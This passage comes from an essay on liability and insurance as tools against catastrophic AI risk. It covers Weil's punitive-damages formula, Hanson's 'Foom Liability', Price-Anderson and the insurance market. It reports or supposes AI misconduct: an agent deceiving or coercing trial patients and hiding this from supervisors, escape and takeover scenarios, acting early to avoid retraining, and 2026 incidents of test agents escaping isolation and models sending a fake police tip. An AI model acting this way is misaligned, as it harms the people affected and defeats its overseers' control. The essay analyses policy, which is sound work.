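A developer may also expect the government to cover some of its losses. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise to refuse help to victims, or to an industry the economy depends on, after a major disaster. The administration's refusal to shield AI companies would be hardest to maintain if hospitals and banks relied on a bankrupt developer's models.

The government can help victims without weakening deterrence if it later recovers the money from the developer. Trout's brief look at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill suggests that the companies responsible got little for free in the end, though they relied on the government's emergency services at first.

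Saving the shareholders' investment is more harmful. The developer with $1.4 trillion to lose would still choose the 1% version if it expected the government to save half of that amount, and it would return to the 5% version only if it expected to keep more than about 82%. But a company that expected to keep half its value would have to be worth $6.7 trillion, rather than $3.3 trillion, before it chose the safest version. A government could avoid this by keeping the company's services running while letting its shareholders lose everything.

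A rescue is also far from certain. Trout points out that a disaster might instead turn the public against the whole industry, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did, and lead to a crackdown.

### Is lack of money the main problem?

In his 2025 article, Trout concludes that it probably isn't. He works for a company that insures AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research. He takes $20 billion to be about the most that commercial insurers would cover, and he found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much, while many start-ups could not. His figures date from mid-2025, when Anthropic was worth around $60 billion. Anthropic's cash alone would now cover $20 billion six times over.

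Trout wanted to know where insurance could make developers more careful, and $20 billion is a sensible test for that. But it is only 0.2% of the harm in the invented project, so it is a poor guide to whether a developer could pay for a pandemic.

Trout also asks readers to imagine that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. He doubts that either man would act much differently, and infers that other forces matter more. But Shavell's theory also implies that they would act much the same, since a developer with $80 billion to lose would still release the 5% version. The thought experiment would be more revealing with $4 trillion.

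Trout's argument about racing is stronger. Companies compete to reduce made-up answers because customers notice them, but precautions against rare disasters bring in little revenue because customers don't notice a slightly lower risk of catastrophe. A start-up can also fail by falling behind its rivals, and its managers probably worry about this more than about a lawsuit that may never come.

This fear can cancel out the effect of having more to lose. Suppose the $40 billion safety method cuts the chance of losing everything in a disaster by 0.9 percentage points, but takes so long that it adds a 1 percentage point chance of a rival driving the developer out of business. Using the method would then raise the developer's overall chance of losing everything, so it would prefer the 1% version however rich it was.

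As evidence that this is already happening, Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband the team working on the control of future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey is weaker evidence about how companies respond to liability, because it shows what researchers think society should do. Anthropic's draft prospectus is more direct evidence. In it, the company said that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, and that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and staff.

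Trout also worries that developers are overconfident. Start-up founders tend to be optimistic, venture capital rewards large gambles, and the industry has not yet had a catastrophe to learn from. Competition between developers may make this worse, because the company willing to build the most powerful agents fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

A developer that thinks every risk is a tenth of its true size will also expect to pay a tenth as much in damages. With $1.4 trillion to lose, it would act like a realistic developer with $140 billion and release the 5% version. Even if it could pay the full $10 trillion, it would make its system no safer than the 1% version.

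### Would executives be careful anyway?

Executives have more to lose than the company's money. A catastrophe could end their careers, send them to prison or kill them, and bankruptcy wouldn't protect them from any of these.

The table of payoffs already accounts for most of the owners' fear of financial ruin. A founder who owns 2% of a $1.4 trillion company would lose $28 billion if it failed, but he also keeps 2% of whatever the company doesn't spend on safety, so he faces the same choice as every other shareholder. Trout adds that owners also fear losing the company's future profits, which can make a firm more careful than its current assets would suggest. But a market valuation already includes those profits, so adding them to the $1.4 trillion would count them twice.

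Shavell lists prison as a remedy because it can deter people who have too little money to pay. But prison requires a crime, and a developer that released the 1% version after taking reasonable care would usually not have committed one. The punishment also cannot keep growing with the harm, because a prison term cannot last longer than the person's life. Prison is probably a better deterrent against specific acts that prosecutors can prove before any disaster, such as faking the results of a safety test.

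How much an executive's fear of dying matters depends on the disaster. The $10 trillion harm corresponds to a million deaths, or about one person in 8,000 worldwide. Spending another $30 billion on safety would reduce an executive's own chance of being killed by roughly one in a million, which is too little to influence anyone.

If the disaster were extinction, the same spending would cut the executive's chance of being killed from 1% to 0.1%. The founder's share of the cost would be $600 million, about 2% of his fortune. Many people would give up 2% of their wealth for that reduction in their own risk. The fear of death could therefore make developers more careful about extinction, where lawsuits are useless.

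But the founder has to believe the 1% estimate, and an overconfident founder won't. He also has to believe that holding back would save him. If he expects a rival to release an equally dangerous model next month, he would pay $600 million and be in just as much danger. Anthropic's behaviour fits this pattern. It delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, but thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

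Even a founder who accepts the estimate and has no rivals would weigh only his own life against a very large gain. By the earlier calculation, society would want the safest version released only if the chance of extinction were below 1 in 500,000. Few people would turn down a fortune to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, which is five times that threshold.

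## Punitive damages in small accidents as a charge for catastrophic risk

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, because courts cannot collect the full cost afterwards. When a model causes a smaller harm in a way that shows it could have done something far worse, the victims would sue, and the court would award punitive damages on top of their compensation to reflect the expected harm from catastrophes that nobody could sue over. The paper is due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027 under a new title, according to Ramakrishnan, and Weil was still presenting the idea in February 2026, in a talk announced by Harvard College (2026).

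Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, and instead of telling its supervisors, it deceives or coerces patients into taking part. Perhaps a few hundred patients fall ill and sue, and the company withdraws the system. The people who deployed it presumably thought it was safe, and they could not have known that the harm would be so limited if it failed. If a reasonable person in their position would have seen a one in a million chance of human extinction, Weil would have them pay a millionth of the value of extinction on top of the patients' compensation. At the $80,000 trillion used earlier for extinction, that is $80 billion.

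### How the formula divides the charge

In a post for technical researchers, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from uninsurable risks, those too large for any defendant or insurer to pay for. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm the defendant could expect to cause. CP/CT is therefore the plaintiff's share of that total.

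EP measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the uninsurable risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable harms.

In the 0.1% version of the invented project, the expected harm is $10 billion. A developer with $200 billion would expect to pay $0.2 billion of that, so N is $9.8 billion. Suppose this version is certain to do $100 million of harm by deceiving patients and another $100 million by making arithmetic mistakes in drug doses. If EP is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the mistakes, the average EP is 0.6. The deceived patients then receive $8.2 billion in punitive damages, and the patients harmed by the dosing mistakes receive $1.6 billion.

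A developer that fixed only the arithmetic would save $100 million in compensation but still owe the full $9.8 billion in punitive damages, now to the deceived patients. A precaution that halved the chance of catastrophe would halve the punitive damages even if it prevented none of the small accidents.

A revealing accident is usually not certain to happen, so the award has to be larger to make up for the times when none does. If there is a 20% chance of one, the total award must be five times N. The formula allows for this because CT is the harm expected beforehand, which is a fifth of the harm done if the accident happens. But Weil also suggests that juries could estimate CT from the harm the system actually did, since its developer would withdraw it after the first revealing accident. That would set the total award at N, and the developer would expect to pay only a fifth of what it should.

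### Why the scheme needs insurance

The table applies the scheme to a developer with $200 billion to lose. It assumes that every version has a 20% chance of a revealing accident, that the accident itself does negligible harm, and that the developer then withdraws the model before anything worse happens.

| Version | Expected harm no court could collect | Award after a revealing accident | What the developer could pay | Developer's expected payoff |
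|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $490bn | $2,450bn | $200bn | +$10bn |
| 1% | $98bn | $490bn | $200bn | +$8bn |
| 0.1% | $9.8bn | $49bn | $49bn | +$10bn |

Without punitive damages, this developer expected to earn $50 billion from the 5% version and $19.8 billion from the 0.1% version. With them, it expects $10 billion from either, and a slightly richer developer would choose the safest version. Under ordinary strict liability, a developer would need about $3.3 trillion to lose before it made that choice. Punitive damages deter more at the same level of wealth because the developer can lose that wealth in a small accident, which has a 20% chance, as well as in a catastrophe, which has a 1% chance.

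But the developer loses the same $200 billion after a revealing accident whether the jury finds it took a 1% or a 5% risk. A slightly poorer developer would still release the 5% version. Weil therefore wants the law to require developers to carry liability insurance before they train or deploy advanced systems.

The developer of the 1% version would need insurance for the $290 billion it couldn't pay itself. A fairly priced policy would cost $58 billion, and the developer would expect to lose $50 billion. For the 5% version, the policy would cost $450 billion and the expected loss would be $440 billion. These losses are the same as under the full charge. If no insurer would sell such large policies, the developer could not release either version.

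Weil said on the AXRP podcast that insurance policies currently tend to cover at most about $10 billion, though his paper treats harms of up to $1 trillion as insurable. He would have the law assume a low limit unless a developer proves that it can buy more coverage. If a developer could show a $100 billion policy, the punitive damages would be based only on the risk of harms above $100 billion.

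Insurance would also remove a danger that Ramakrishnan describes. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so while the case is pending it may take an even greater risk in the hope of earning enough to save the company. For example, a developer with $200 billion in assets that faced a $490 billion award might release its next model sooner.

### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar proposal in *Foom Liability* (2023). "Foom" is slang for a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than some people, but wanted a policy that would do a lot of good if the risk is high and little harm if it is low. Because many specific things must go wrong for the scenario to happen, he expects many near misses for every full disaster. For example, an AI system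 might fail to hide its plans, or escape but be unable to do much damage. If owners had to pay more for closer misses, they would also work harder to prevent the full disaster.

Hanson would make owners strictly liable for damages of

D = (M + H) × Fⁿ

where H is the harm to the victims and n is how many of eight conditions contributed to it. The conditions are that the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide scope of tasks, deceived people intentionally, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself or stole other people's property, or that its owners monitored it negligently. The law would choose M, which is above zero, and F, which is above one.

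Suppose M is $100 million, F is 3 and the clinical trial did $300 million of harm. The developer would owe $3.6 billion if only agency and deception contributed, and $2.6 trillion if all eight conditions did. Hanson would also require insurance for harms that might exceed the owner's wealth.

Weil says Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubts this one would limit it much, since a system can be partly self-improving or somewhat deceptive. He also sees no reason to weight all eight conditions equally. The formula also leaves out the probability of catastrophe. The 1% and 0.1% versions of the invented project might meet the same conditions, so the developer would owe the same damages for either. It would then gain nothing from the extra $30 billion of safety spending unless that spending also made small accidents rarer or milder. Weil would accept a fixed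 formula in a statute if juries could easily estimate its inputs, but he doesn't think anyone has the technical knowledge to write one yet.

Weil and Hanson would not give all of the punitive damages to the victims. Weil would send part to an AI safety fund, and Hanson later suggested a "much more diffuse recipient". If the victims received everything, 300 patients sharing $49 billion would get about $163 million each, and people would have a reason to provoke AI systems into harming them.

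Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most prominent people predicting that AI will kill everyone, said he could see Hanson's rule "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide. A response to Hanson, also titled *Foom Liability*, says its author first thought the rule was almost a total ban on developing human-level AI. The author later came to see it as a modest improvement on a pause, and proposed that the most ambitious developers insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

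### What if no warning comes?

The scheme collects nothing if the first serious accident is the catastrophe. AXRP's interviewer, Daniel Filan, worried that the most capable systems might either behave well or do something terrible without getting caught.

Weil replies that the scheme doesn't need many accidents, or in principle any, because developers respond to the awards they expect. It only needs a high probability that a dangerous system would do something revealing before it did something catastrophic. A system might do so because it cares only about finishing its task and doesn't mind getting caught afterwards. It might also scam people on the internet to build up resources, then try to take over and fail. Weil adds that a system might act too early because it expects its developer to retrain it and change its goals.

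How likely a revealing accident must be depends on how much the developer can pay. If a developer has $200 billion and the catastrophe would do $10 trillion in harm, a revealing accident must be at least 49 times as likely as the catastrophe, or the award will exceed the developer's assets. The 0.1% version meets this condition if the chance of a revealing accident is 20%. If that chance were only 2%, the award would be $490 billion, and an uninsured developer would go back to the 5% version, from which it would expect to earn $46 billion.

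Punitive damages can become too large to pay when warnings are rare and already close to a disaster, as in virus laboratories. Weil would welcome the scheme's spread to gain-of-function research, where the accident that reveals the risk would be a worker's infection. In Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, such an infection has a probability of 0.2% a year and starts a pandemic one time in 20. To recover an expected harm of $20 billion a year, the award for one infected worker would have to be about $10 trillion. No laboratory could pay that, so in practice the scheme would depend on whether the laboratory could find an insurer.

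Weil concedes in an Institute for Law & AI article that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warnings, and he told the AXRP podcast that such risks would need other policies. Nobody knows what share of catastrophic risk they make up.

### Firms that remove the warning and keep the risk

Weil told AXRP he worries that a developer might prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. For example, the developer could stop its system from running clinical trials but leave it just as likely to deceive people elsewhere.

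The formula reduces a developer's incentive to hide the danger, provided the developer can pay the full award and the jury knows how unlikely a revealing accident had become. If the developer of the 0.1% version cut the chance of such an accident from 20% to 10%, the award would double to $98 billion and its expected payment would stay the same. The developer of the more dangerous 1% version already can't pay the full award, so each percentage point it takes off the chance of a revealing accident saves it $2 billion in expected payments. It therefore has a stronger incentive to hide the danger, unless it has to insure the whole award. And if a developer could prevent every compensable accident, it would owe no punitive damages at all, as Weil acknowledges.

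Punitive damages would also give developers even more reason not to look for dangers. Weil's N depends on what the developer knew or reasonably should have known, so deliberate ignorance would not be a complete defence, but a plaintiff would have to show what a proper test would have found.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could instead make a developer that injured someone pay extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired competent independent investigators to look for such risks. Courts could apply this rule more easily than Weil's, because they would need to know only what the developer did, not the probability of a catastrophe. But the rule wouldn't charge an open and diligent developer for the risk that remained.

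### Could a jury estimate the risk?

Weil would have juries rely on model evaluations, which test what a model can do and what it tends to do. For each route to a catastrophe, evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research would estimate the probability that the model could take it and the probability that it would if it could. If those probabilities were 10% and 1%, and the harm would be $10 trillion, that route would add $10 billion to the expected harm. The sum over all the routes is a minimum estimate, because evaluators may have missed some.

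The jury would have to estimate the risk as it looked before the accident. Reid Hastie and W. Kip Viscusi argued that juries are likely to set punitive damages badly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, disputes that their research supports this conclusion. Weil's scheme makes the task harder than usual because it also lets jurors treat the way a system failed as evidence of what its developer should have known, so they would have to consider the accident when judging the developer's knowledge but ignore it when estimating the risk.

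Weil's argument that juries need only be right on average fails if the developer can't pay the largest awards. Suppose one jury in ten awarded $490 billion against the 0.1% version and the other nine awarded nothing. The average award would be the correct $49 billion, but a developer with $200 billion would pay only $20 billion on average. Experts could easily disagree enough about the risk to produce such different awards. Fouchier's and his critics' estimates of the risk from a single laboratory differed by a factor of tens of millions.

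Trout, who prefers fees set before release, objects that such awards are too noisy a signal to guide engineers. If each model had a 20% chance of causing a revealing accident, the first accident would come, on average, with the developer's fifth model, and the verdict might come years later, about a model it no longer sold. Large expected damages could still persuade executives to delay a release, but they would give engineers little help in choosing between two safeguards. Engineers would need earlier feedback from evaluators or insurers.

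The value of the harm is also in doubt. Tort awards leave out what a life was worth to the person who lost it, so survivors can claim only for their own losses. A quick, painless extinction would leave no survivors, so on a strictly logical reading, the compensatory damages that Weil wants to charge in advance would be zero. He doesn't expect a court that accepted the rest of his argument to reach that conclusion, but he would like legislatures to change the rule.

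### Malice and the Constitution

American courts normally award punitive damages only against a defendant who acted maliciously or recklessly. A developer that took reasonable care and released the 1% version would usually not meet that standard.

The economic case against this requirement predates the debate about AI. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that if only one in four victims sues, a defendant who compensates only those victims pays for a quarter of the harm, so the court should multiply the damages by four even if the defendant meant no harm. Calandrillo (2012) agrees that courts should award punitive damages whenever a defendant has previously escaped liability, whether on purpose or by luck. Weil extends the argument beyond uncompensated harms to include harms that never happened.

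Courts have not followed Polinsky and Shavell, and Weil doesn't expect them to follow him. Many people see punitive damages as a way for society to express disapproval, and find it wrong to punish a company that behaved well. Weil also says it would be odd for courts to drop the requirement of bad conduct only for AI.

The requirement would not protect every developer. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would expose itself to punitive damages if it defended a release by saying it had no way to reduce the risk of egregiously dangerous behaviour. But a court that awarded them would not have to base the amount on the expected harm.

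A state legislature could remove the requirement, though Weil admits that when legislatures reform tort law they almost always make suing harder. He hopes that if politicians ever seriously consider banning large models, a law that makes developers pay for the risk will look moderate.

Any such law would still have to satisfy the Constitution's due process clause. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards much above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be lawful. Calandrillo calls this limit arbitrary. If the clinical trial did $300 million of harm, nine times that would be $2.7 billion, far less than the $49 billion the scheme requires for even the safest version. The limit would be the same for all three versions, so the award would no longer reflect the differences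 in their risk.

Weil replies that a statute could give developers fair warning of what they might owe, which is one of the Court's concerns, but fair warning may not be enough. The Court has sometimes let judges consider harm that a defendant could have caused but didn't. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), however, it limited this to potential harm to the plaintiff, and said that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are not in the case. A patient from the clinical trial could argue that the system might have killed him, but nearly all of Weil's N comes from the risk to everyone else.

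### The incidents of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face was roughly the kind of revealing accident Weil had described, but the company lost little and chose not to sue.

Suppose it had sued and proved a loss of $5 million, a figure invented for illustration. Under existing law, it would have had to show recklessness to get punitive damages. At nine times the compensation, those damages would have been $45 million, less than half the value of the computing power that its chief executive asked OpenAI to provide.

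Under Weil's formula, the award would depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody has measured. N is $80 billion if a reasonable developer would have seen a one in a million chance that the test would lead to extinction, and $80 million if the chance was one in a billion. In either case, the court would then have to increase the award to allow for the chance that the test would end without an accident that revealed the risk.

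OpenAI could argue that the agents' only goal seems to have been to pass the test. Weil accepts that a developer may not have risked much if it was justifiably confident that its system had such narrow goals. A company surprised by its own agents' escape would find it hard to prove that its confidence was justified. The case would also score highly on EP, because better isolation would also help to contain a more dangerous agent.

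Hanson's checklist would not give a clear answer either. The AI systems were acting as agents and probably had a wide scope of tasks, and reaching five of Hugging Face's customer datasets might count as stealing. Lawyers could argue about whether the systems deceived anyone, whether escaping the test amounted to fighting their owner for control, and whether OpenAI monitored them negligently. With the same M and F as before, damages would be $2.8 billion if three conditions were met and $77 billion if six were.

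Punitive damages would penalise a developer that disclosed an accident in a safety test, and so discourage both testing and disclosure. A court could allow for this by counting only the risk that the test created, not the risk of a release that hadn't happened.

Some recent proposals would not cover the incident. The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) imposes strict liability only after at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It applies to disasters that a developer may be unable to pay for, and leaves out the small accidents for which Weil would impose punitive damages. California's lawsuit doesn't require a victim to come forward, but the civil penalties it seeks are not based on how much worse the incident could have been.

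Weil's scheme imposes no punitive damages for an incident that reveals a danger but injures nobody. The fake tip that Anthropic's models sent to the police may be an example. If nobody suffered a loss that a court would compensate, CP is zero, and so are the punitive damages.

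## Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Weil's and Hanson's schemes both depend on insurance, because an award of hundreds of billions of dollars fully deters only a developer that can pay it. Nearly every US state already requires drivers to carry liability insurance. A law for AI could similarly forbid developers to train or release their most capable models without insurance that covers harm to third parties.

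### Turning an uncertain bill into a premium

Compulsory insurance makes a developer pay a premium before it releases a model, whereas it may never have to pay damages after a disaster. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) gives two reasons why this matters. A developer with little money has to pay for risks it could otherwise leave to its victims. An overconfident developer has to pay a premium based on its insurer's estimate of the risk, which is higher than its own.

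The overconfident developer in the earlier example had $1.4 trillion to lose and thought every risk was a tenth of its true size, so it released the 5% version of the hypothetical project. Suppose the law made it buy $1.4 trillion of cover from an insurer that knew the true risks and charged a fair premium. The premium would be $70 billion for the 5% version, $14 billion for the 1% version and $1.4 billion for the 0.1% version. The developer would lose $10 billion on the 5% version and earn $36 billion on the 1% version, so it would release the 1% version whatever it believed about the danger. A start-up with no assets would make the same choice.

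This works only if the insurer can tell the versions apart. If it charged $14 billion for every version, the developer would earn $46 billion from the 5% version and $36 billion from the 1% version. The developer would choose the more dangerous one, and the insurer would lose $56 billion on average. Insurers call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once somebody else bears the loss.

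An insurer therefore has good reason to find out what it is insuring. It can inspect the developer's tests and security, charge less if its safeguards are better, and require particular precautions as a condition of the policy. It can also make the developer pay the first part of any loss, and refuse claims if the developer broke the terms. Trout adds in his 2025 article that some insurers pay for safety research and lobby governments for stricter rules. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers, contrasts insurers with private certifiers, who lose nothing directly if they approve a dangerous model.

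But an insurer cares only about the losses it has promised to pay. Suppose the policy covers $200 billion. Spending $10 billion on safety would reduce the insurer's expected claims by $8 billion, so requiring that spending would leave the insurer and the developer together $2 billion worse off, even though society would be $390 billion better off. The insurer would do better to accept a $10 billion premium and cover the version with a 5% risk.

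Where insurance is compulsory, an insurer's refusal to cover a developer works as a ban. That is a good result if the insurer refuses because the developer's safeguards are poor, since the developer can improve them and get cover. But if the insurer refuses because it can't judge the risk or has too little capital, even the safest developer has to stop.

### How the Price-Anderson Act works

The main American model for insuring a catastrophic risk is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because private companies were unwilling to build nuclear power plants that could bankrupt them. At first, insurers offered $60 million of coverage per reactor, the government promised another $500 million, and the Act limited liability to the total. In 1975, Congress began to replace the government's share with money from the industry.

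The operator of a large reactor must buy liability insurance, and since January 2024 the required amount has been $500 million per site. If an accident causes more damage than that, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, spread over several years. With roughly 95 reactors, this second layer comes to about $15 billion. The two layers and a 5% surcharge provide a little over $16 billion, and liability is capped at that total. Congress has promised to do whatever it decides is necessary to compensate people for damage above the cap, but nobody is automatically required to pay.

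The Act also simplifies claims. If regulators declare a serious release of radiation an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators give up most of their defences, which makes them strictly liable in practice. The operator's insurance and the industry pool pay even if the company that designed the reactor was at fault. Many other countries go further and let victims sue only the operator.

These terms have never had a large test in the United States. Regulators decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so its victims had to rely on ordinary state law. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

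The 2011 Fukushima accident was far more expensive. In 2023 the Japanese government put the total cost at 23.4 trillion yen, or about $156 billion at 150 yen to the dollar. About 8 trillion yen of that is for dismantling the reactors, which liability insurance would not cover. The remaining $100 billion or so, for compensation and cleaning up the surrounding area, is about six times the American cap.

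Japanese law put no limit on what Tepco, the operator of the Fukushima plant, would owe for an accident. But it required only 120 billion yen of financial security, less than 1% of the eventual compensation and clean-up costs. Tepco could not pay the rest, and the government had to rescue it. American law limits what an operator owes, but more money would be available to victims without a government rescue than was available in Japan.

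### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics say the cap on nuclear operators' liability is a subsidy, because operators don't pay for harm above it, and that it encourages them to take risks. Defenders reply that a bankrupt operator wouldn't pay for that harm either, and that operators accept strict liability and contribute to a shared pool in exchange for the cap. They disagree partly about what to compare the cap with. It is clearly a subsidy compared with charging operators for the full expected harm, but much less of one compared with ordinary bankruptcy.

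Economists have disagreed about how much the cap on nuclear liability is worth. Dubin and Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million a year per reactor. Heyes and Liston-Heyes corrected their calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put the value at about $600,000 and stressed how uncertain the figure was.

Most of this uncertainty is about how likely a very large accident is. If a reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm to outsiders, the harm above the cap would average about $840,000 a year. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the average would be $8.4 million. Neither sum is large for a reactor that sells hundreds of millions of dollars of electricity a year.

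The cap probably does little to reduce reactor safety, because operators have other reasons to be careful. An accident can destroy a plant worth billions, and a federal regulator tells operators which precautions to take and can shut them down. The industry pool gives operators little direct reason for care, since careless operators pay no more into it after an accident than careful ones. No federal regulator licenses AI models in the same way, so a similar cap for AI developers could reduce safety more.

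### Trout's version for AI

Trout's 2024 paper proposes a similar regime for what he calls critical AI occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law would define them by criteria such as the money lost, the way the system failed, the kind of weapon involved or damage to critical infrastructure. The developer would have to carry insurance, and its liability for these events would be strict, exclusive and limited.

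Strict liability would remove most defences based on how careful the developer or the victim had been. Exclusive liability would protect the companies that adapted the model or rented out the computers it ran on. Trout wants exclusive liability partly because, if victims could sue every company involved, an insurer that covered several of them might have to pay several times for one disaster.

The drawback is that a protected company has less reason to be careful. If a business removed a model's safeguards before selling it, the developer would have to pay for any resulting harm. Trout argues that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and that companies further down the supply chain play a smaller role as models become more autonomous. The argument is more convincing for an agent that escapes than for a model that a customer has deliberately altered.

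Trout gives several reasons for the cap. Insurers could not offer affordable cover without one, and high premiums might prevent models that would benefit many people. Bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, so the law would improve on this by setting the cap well above what developers could afford and requiring them to insure up to it. He also thinks that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would probably reduce developers' activity without making them more careful.

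The hypothetical project doesn't fit this last claim, because its developer starts spending on safety only when it has more than $250 billion at stake. Trout would be right if developers had already taken every useful precaution, but the rushed testing he describes in his 2025 article suggests they haven't.

AI companies have also become much richer since 2024. Anthropic may now be worth around $2 trillion, so a $200 billion cap would be well below what its shareholders could lose. In the invented project, a developer with $1.4 trillion at stake released the 1% version. If the law capped its liability at $200 billion, and a disaster cost it nothing else, it would release the 5% version instead. A fixed cap can therefore make a rich developer less careful, even if it makes a poor one more careful. The law could avoid this by raising the cap as the largest developers grow richer.

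*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) instead proposes three layers: compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for smaller and more frequent losses, and federal reinsurance for the most extreme ones. Trout also leaves the largest risks to the government, and in a separate paper he proposes that the government charge developers fees for those risks.

### What insurers sell in late 2026

No insurer sells nearly as much cover as these schemes would need. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers a policy for AI model errors with a limit of $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. In the same article, George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use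 investor funds* relayed a report that OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money instead.

Anthropic similarly warns investors in its prospectus that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, CBS News reports. The company also calls the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" and says it may be unable to get some cover on reasonable terms or at all, according to the National Law Review. Warnings in a prospectus tend to be broad because companies use them to list everything that could go wrong, but insurers and brokers are saying much the same.

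| Amount of cover or loss | Size |
|---|---|
| Munich Re's limit for errors by AI models | $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks in 2025 | $300 million |
| Price-Anderson cap | About $16 billion |
| Most that commercial insurers would cover, in Trout's 2025 estimate | $20 billion |
| Liability at which the invented developer chooses the 1% version | $250 billion |
| Liability at which it chooses the 0.1% version | $3.3 trillion |

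If a legislature made insurance compulsory today and required $50 million of cover, a fair premium would be $2.5 million for the version with a 5% risk of catastrophe and $50,000 for the version with a 0.1% risk. No developer would spend $40 billion on safety to save $2.45 million in premiums. If the legislature required $250 billion of cover instead, no developer could buy the policy, so the law would in effect ban every version, including the safest.

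Insurers are removing AI from the ordinary policies of businesses that use it. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, published forms that exclude harm from generative AI. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* reports that a review of filings in 49 states and the District of Columbia found 4,078 records of such exclusions by the end of July 2026, with 2,369 already in force. The review comes from a company that sells insurance, and it counts forms that insurers may attach to policies rather than customers who have them. AIG, for example, told a regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

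The broadest form excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury that arise from generative AI. Cyber insurance often excludes bodily injury too, as Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic* explains. If an AI agent disabled a hospital's network and patients died, their families' claims against a business that used the agent might not be covered by either policy. The business would then have to pay the claims itself, and might not be able to.

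Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes the exclusions and says it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes them. But most policies still don't mention AI. Aon, another large broker, estimates that such policies cover more than 90% of insured AI risks, so many insurers are carrying risks they have never priced.

### Why insurers stay out

Insurance works best when many customers face separate risks. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1% chance a year of making a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, about 100 businesses will claim in a typical year, and rarely more than 130. The insurer can collect a little over $100 million in premiums and be fairly sure of paying every claim.

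Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance each year that it fails and harms every one of them. The average loss is still $100 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, so it needs $10 billion ready at all times. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company, AI Central reports. He worries about a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once.

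Keeping so much money ready is expensive even if the disaster never happens. Suppose the insurer of the invented project needed a dollar of capital for every dollar of cover, and investors wanted 5% for putting it at risk for a year. A $250 billion policy would cost $12.5 billion more than a fair premium, however safe the model was. The developer would choose the 1% version if the law required between $250 billion and about $830 billion of cover. Above that, it could not make a profit on any version, so no requirement would lead it to release the 0.1% version. Insurers that also cover unrelated risks, such as storms, can back several of them with the same capital and charge less. They probably could not do this for cover larger than the capital of the whole reinsurance industry.

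Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Trout points out that nuclear insurers had the same problem and used engineers' models of how accidents could happen. AI insurers would have to do the same, and their estimates might differ as much as those for the ferret experiments.

A reactor changes little from year to year, but a developer may replace its best AI model several times during a single policy. Some policies avoid this problem by covering only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer can't explain, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. These terms reduce the insurer's risk, but they don't help much with AI agents that behave in ways nobody declared, or with models that their own developers can't fully explain.

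### When does insurance reduce risk?

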